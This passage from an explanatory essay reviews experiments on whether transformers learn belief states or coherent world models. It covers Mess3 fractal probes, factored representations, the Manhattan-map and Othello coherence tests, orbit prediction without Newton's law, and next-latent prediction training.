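The main test used Mess3, the source with three hidden states and uncountably many causal states. Each belief about the three hidden states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The network's residual stream had 64 dimensions, and regression on the last layer's activations found a plane in which they closely reproduced the fractal.

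A regression on 64 activations could fit well by chance, because its 65 adjustable numbers (one weight per activation plus a constant) can usually match any values on 65 inputs. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 80 per cent, where the error was about the same. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the shape of the fractal but removed its connection to the data. The regression then put every input at the centre of the triangle. With the correct assignment, the fractal emerged gradually as the network learned to predict.

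For Mess3, however, the belief state corresponds closely to the probabilities of the next symbol. The last layer has to supply those probabilities, so the fractal could be a by-product of accurate prediction. A second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. An ideal observer can have 36 beliefs about this source, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

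The trained network represented these beliefs differently. The distances between their representations closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the differences between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The regression worked on all the layers together but not on the last layer alone. This makes sense because later positions can use the earlier layers through attention, while the model uses the last layer's output only to predict the next symbol.

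A network can learn finer distinctions than its source's hidden states, and exact prediction requires them. For Mess3, representing the beliefs takes only two dimensions, but storing their exact values would take unlimited precision. A transformer can recompute a belief from the earlier symbols in its context instead of carrying it forward.

### What a linear probe can establish

A *linear probe* is a regression that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new data, the activations contain the quantity in a form that later layers could easily use, though they may not use it. The result can also depend on how the experimenter describes the source. For the board game Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the labels for the squares stay fixed or switch with the player whose turn it is. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent,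 because it may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Changing a network's activations and seeing how its predictions change gives stronger evidence. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) applies this method to 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The data consist of groups of three symbols in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause is plus or minus with equal probability, and each effect has the same sign as the cause with probability p. The three contexts use separate symbols and have p values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

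If p is 0.9, one plus effect makes a plus cause 90 per cent likely. Two plus effects raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8 per cent, and two effects of opposite sign leave the odds even. Each effect raises or lowers the log odds by one fixed unit, so after one or two effects the ideal belief has five possible values: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

After the attention layer that combines the symbols, the networks' activations distinguished only plus, minus and undecided, so one plus effect looked the same as two. Most of the missing difference came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size. This step magnified the activations more after two effects because they were smaller. A probe placed right after attention would therefore find a cruder belief than the one behind the network's predictions.

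Mohammadpour and Franke then shifted the activations along the belief direction. In the example, raising the probability of a plus cause from 90 to 98.8 per cent should raise the probability that an unseen effect is plus from 82 to 89 per cent. The networks' predictions for the cause and effect moved together roughly as Bayes's rule requires. This shows that the networks used the belief, which a probe alone could not have shown.

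Comparing the networks with the known optimum also showed where they fell short. During training, each network had one context in which it never had to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so it could handle these cases only by applying what it had learned in the other contexts. Its predictions in these cases were far better than chance, but their average excess loss was about ten times the average over all positions. After two matching effects, its prediction was less confident than the evidence justified.

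### Sources made of separate parts

A source with several independent parts has many joint states, but a predictor can track each part separately. Suppose an observer believes that one hidden switch is on with probability 70 per cent and a second with probability 40 per cent. If the beliefs are independent, the probability that both are on is 28 per cent, and the probabilities of the other three combinations can be calculated the same way. Two numbers are therefore enough to describe the observer's belief, whereas an arbitrary belief about four combinations takes three.

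For N parts with three states each, the *joint representation* takes $3^N - 1$ dimensions and the *factored representation* takes 2N. For ten parts, these are 59,048 and 20 dimensions.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks learn the joint or the factored representation. The source had five parts, three Mess3 processes and two from a broader class of sources, and the beliefs about each part vary in two dimensions. At each step, the outputs of the five parts together determined one of 432 symbols, and the symbol's number did not indicate that it had parts. The joint representation would take 242 dimensions and the factored one 10.

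At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. This number fell to 11 and stayed there. By the same measure, ideal beliefs would take 10 dimensions in factored form and 135 in joint form. The main network was 120 dimensions wide, so it couldn't hold the complete joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

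Further tests supported the factored interpretation. When Shai and colleagues varied one part of the source and held the other four fixed, the activations changed mainly in about two dimensions, and the dimensions for different parts were nearly at right angles. The separation began in the input table, which turns each symbol into a list of activations. The table used about 12 dimensions, the number that separate codes for the five outputs require. Networks also learned factored representations when each part depended on the outputs of the parts before it, as long as an observer could still update the beliefs about each part separately from the observed symbols. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though less clearly at larger widths.

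When the parts are independent, the 10 numbers in the factored form determine all 242, so it predicts just as well with fewer dimensions. It carries the same information and does not reduce the minimum memory needed for exact prediction, but it shows that a network does not need a separate dimension for every joint state of its source.

Factoring becomes less accurate when beliefs about the parts are linked. If an observer learns that the two switches are in the same position, but not which position, each is still 50 per cent likely to be on, so the two separate probabilities leave out the fact that the switches match. Shai and colleagues created such links by replacing some symbols with random ones. Beliefs about the five parts become linked because a genuine symbol is evidence about all of them, a random one is evidence about none, and the observer can't tell which kind it has seen.

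At every noise level, the networks first settled near 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and made better predictions. For part of training, the networks had a lower-dimensional and less accurate representation than the source required, even when they had the capacity for a better one.

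Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. That is plausible, but the networks may instead have learned the largest effects first, and the links between the parts may be smaller. The measure also ignores up to 5 per cent of the variation, which could contain information about the links.

### When the parts interact

An observer can hold separate beliefs about the parts of a system even when those parts constantly influence each other. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial agents in a loop, where each agent's output is another's input. It proves for two such agents that if an observer starts with independent beliefs about them and sees everything they exchange, those beliefs stay independent. This is because the agents influence each other only through the messages the observer sees.

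One experiment used a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent passes its output to the next. Tracking N agents jointly takes $9^N - 1$ dimensions, while tracking them separately takes only 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions compared with 40. With three, four and five agents, joint beliefs would take 19, 52 and 124 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation. The trained networks needed far fewer, and matched the number for separate beliefs to within one dimension.

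Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced a network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. In a system of two agents, this moved the network's prediction roughly 98 per cent of the way to the one an ideal predictor would make with the new belief. The network therefore used its beliefs about each agent separately. The method did not work for every source they tried.

Hiding part of the data increased the number of dimensions needed for prediction. In another system of two agents, an ideal observer who saw both agents' outputs needed 8 dimensions, but one who saw only one agent's outputs needed about 22, because the hidden outputs would have kept its beliefs about the two agents separate. Trained networks used an average of 16 dimensions with full data and 27 with partial data, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The agents were the same in both cases, so the structure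 a predictor needs depends on what it observes as well as on the source.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

In other experiments, networks predicted well without a consistent model of the process behind their data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, as the known structure. Transformers read a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east", and learned to predict the next direction.

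Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules if it always allows exactly the valid next steps, but a model that is nearly always right can be far from recovering them. In one of their examples, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that allows all seven columns at every move will produce a valid move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

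They therefore added two tests. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The *distinction* test checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible in one situation but not in another.

| Training routes | Valid next direction | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
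|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A successful probe may reveal little about the rest of a model. A probe could nearly always recover the current location from the network trained on shortest routes, yet that network usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. Maps reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much more accurate, so scattered mistakes can't explain those flaws.

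The compression test can fail a model over a difference that hardly affects its loss. The test counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above a threshold, here 1 per cent, so a model that gives a turn 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after another would fail. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test without such a threshold.

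Testing the networks with detours gives evidence that doesn't depend on the threshold. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent when each direction had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random valid one. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when detours replaced three quarters of its directions.

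The source in these experiments is a collection of routes, not the city. Efficient routes seldom show what to do after a wrong turn, so a network can predict them well without a complete map. Networks trained on random walks, which cover many more situations, learned a more complete map. Similarly, the Othello network trained on artificial games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Varied data seem to matter here much as varied tasks do in the theorems about agents.

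### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

They then trained the network further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already represented the planets' masses, distances and velocities should have needed little new data. A program that searched for a formula to fit the predictions found a different and meaningless law for each of five groups of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance between the planet and its sun. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it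 was given the true masses and distances.

Part of this failure may come from missing information. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit if the sun is far heavier. Predicting positions perfectly therefore requires little information about the planet's mass. Missing information doesn't explain the errors about distance, which the network could compute from the positions.

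Vafa and colleagues trained networks on many small, made-up tasks in which the answer depended only on the true state. They checked whether a network gave the same answer for two sequences that led to the same state, and different answers when the states differed. Networks did fairly well on a line with a few positions, but got worse as the number of positions grew. They did worse still on Othello, although about 90 per cent of the moves they ranked highest were legal.

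The networks tended to group positions with the same legal next moves. When one learned to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. This grouping is coarser than causal states, which group histories only when their whole futures have the same probabilities. The network trained on random bits and their comparison kept finer distinctions, perhaps because 36 beliefs are much easier to learn than the vast number of Othello boards.

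### Training for compact belief states

Ordinary training doesn't force a transformer to summarise the past at each position, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training task that encourages such summaries. A small extra network has to predict the transformer's next *hidden state* (the activations of its last layer) from the current hidden state and the next token.

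If both the token and the hidden-state predictions are exact, the hidden state must contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. The current hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token. Together with that token, it also gives the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The theorem still allows the hidden state to contain unnecessary information, because a hidden state that recorded the entire past would also meet its conditions.

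In practice, the extra task made the hidden states more compact. On random walks through Manhattan, their effective number of dimensions fell from 160 to 53. The compression score rose from 65 to 71 per cent, and the share of routes that were valid when detours were frequent rose from 85 to 95 per cent. Another method, which predicts several tokens ahead, reduced the dimensions almost as much, to 58, and produced the same share of valid routes, but its compression score was only 64 per cent. Using few dimensions therefore doesn't guarantee that a network treats equivalent pasts alike.

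The ordinary transformer in this comparison also did better than the one in the 2024 study, which scored 50 per cent for compression and 74 per cent with detours. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after the first. Some of the incoherence in the earlier study may therefore have come from too little training.

The benefits for language were less clear. On short children's stories, the hidden states contained more information about words up to 20 tokens ahead, and next-token accuracy didn't fall. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, the best version raised the average score on a set of language tests only from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent. Its loss on new web text was about 0.05 bits per token higher than the ordinary model's. More compact beliefs may still help with planning.

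### From small sources to language models

Experiments on small artificial sources show what networks can learn, but not what large language models contain. These sources have a few hidden states or a few simple parts, and a small network can predict them almost perfectly. Text contains far more structure than any model can hold, so a language model has to leave much of it out. The experiments on factored representations suggest that links between parts may be among the first things a network leaves out, but they can't show which links in language a model would drop.

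The method is also hard to transfer, because the regression needs the true belief state for every input, and nobody can calculate this for English. Ehrlich and colleagues think the crucial next step is to find belief states without knowing them in advance. They add that several different sets of parts can often produce the same data, and that it is unclear which set a network would use. Counting dimensions may also mislead, since a large network can store many features in overlapping directions.

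Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under even more pressure to factor, because the joint representation of a complex world could never fit in the model. This is a good reason to expect some factoring, but the model's parts may not match the real parts of the source. A model could also save space by keeping a collection of rules that work in common situations, as the Manhattan and Othello networks seem to have done.

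Researchers can test a language model from its answers alone when the rules are simple enough. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave several models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was only 21 per cent. The models are now several generations old, and the test doesn't measure their activations, so it can't show whether GPT-4 failed to represent the right set of seating plans or represented it but failed to use it.
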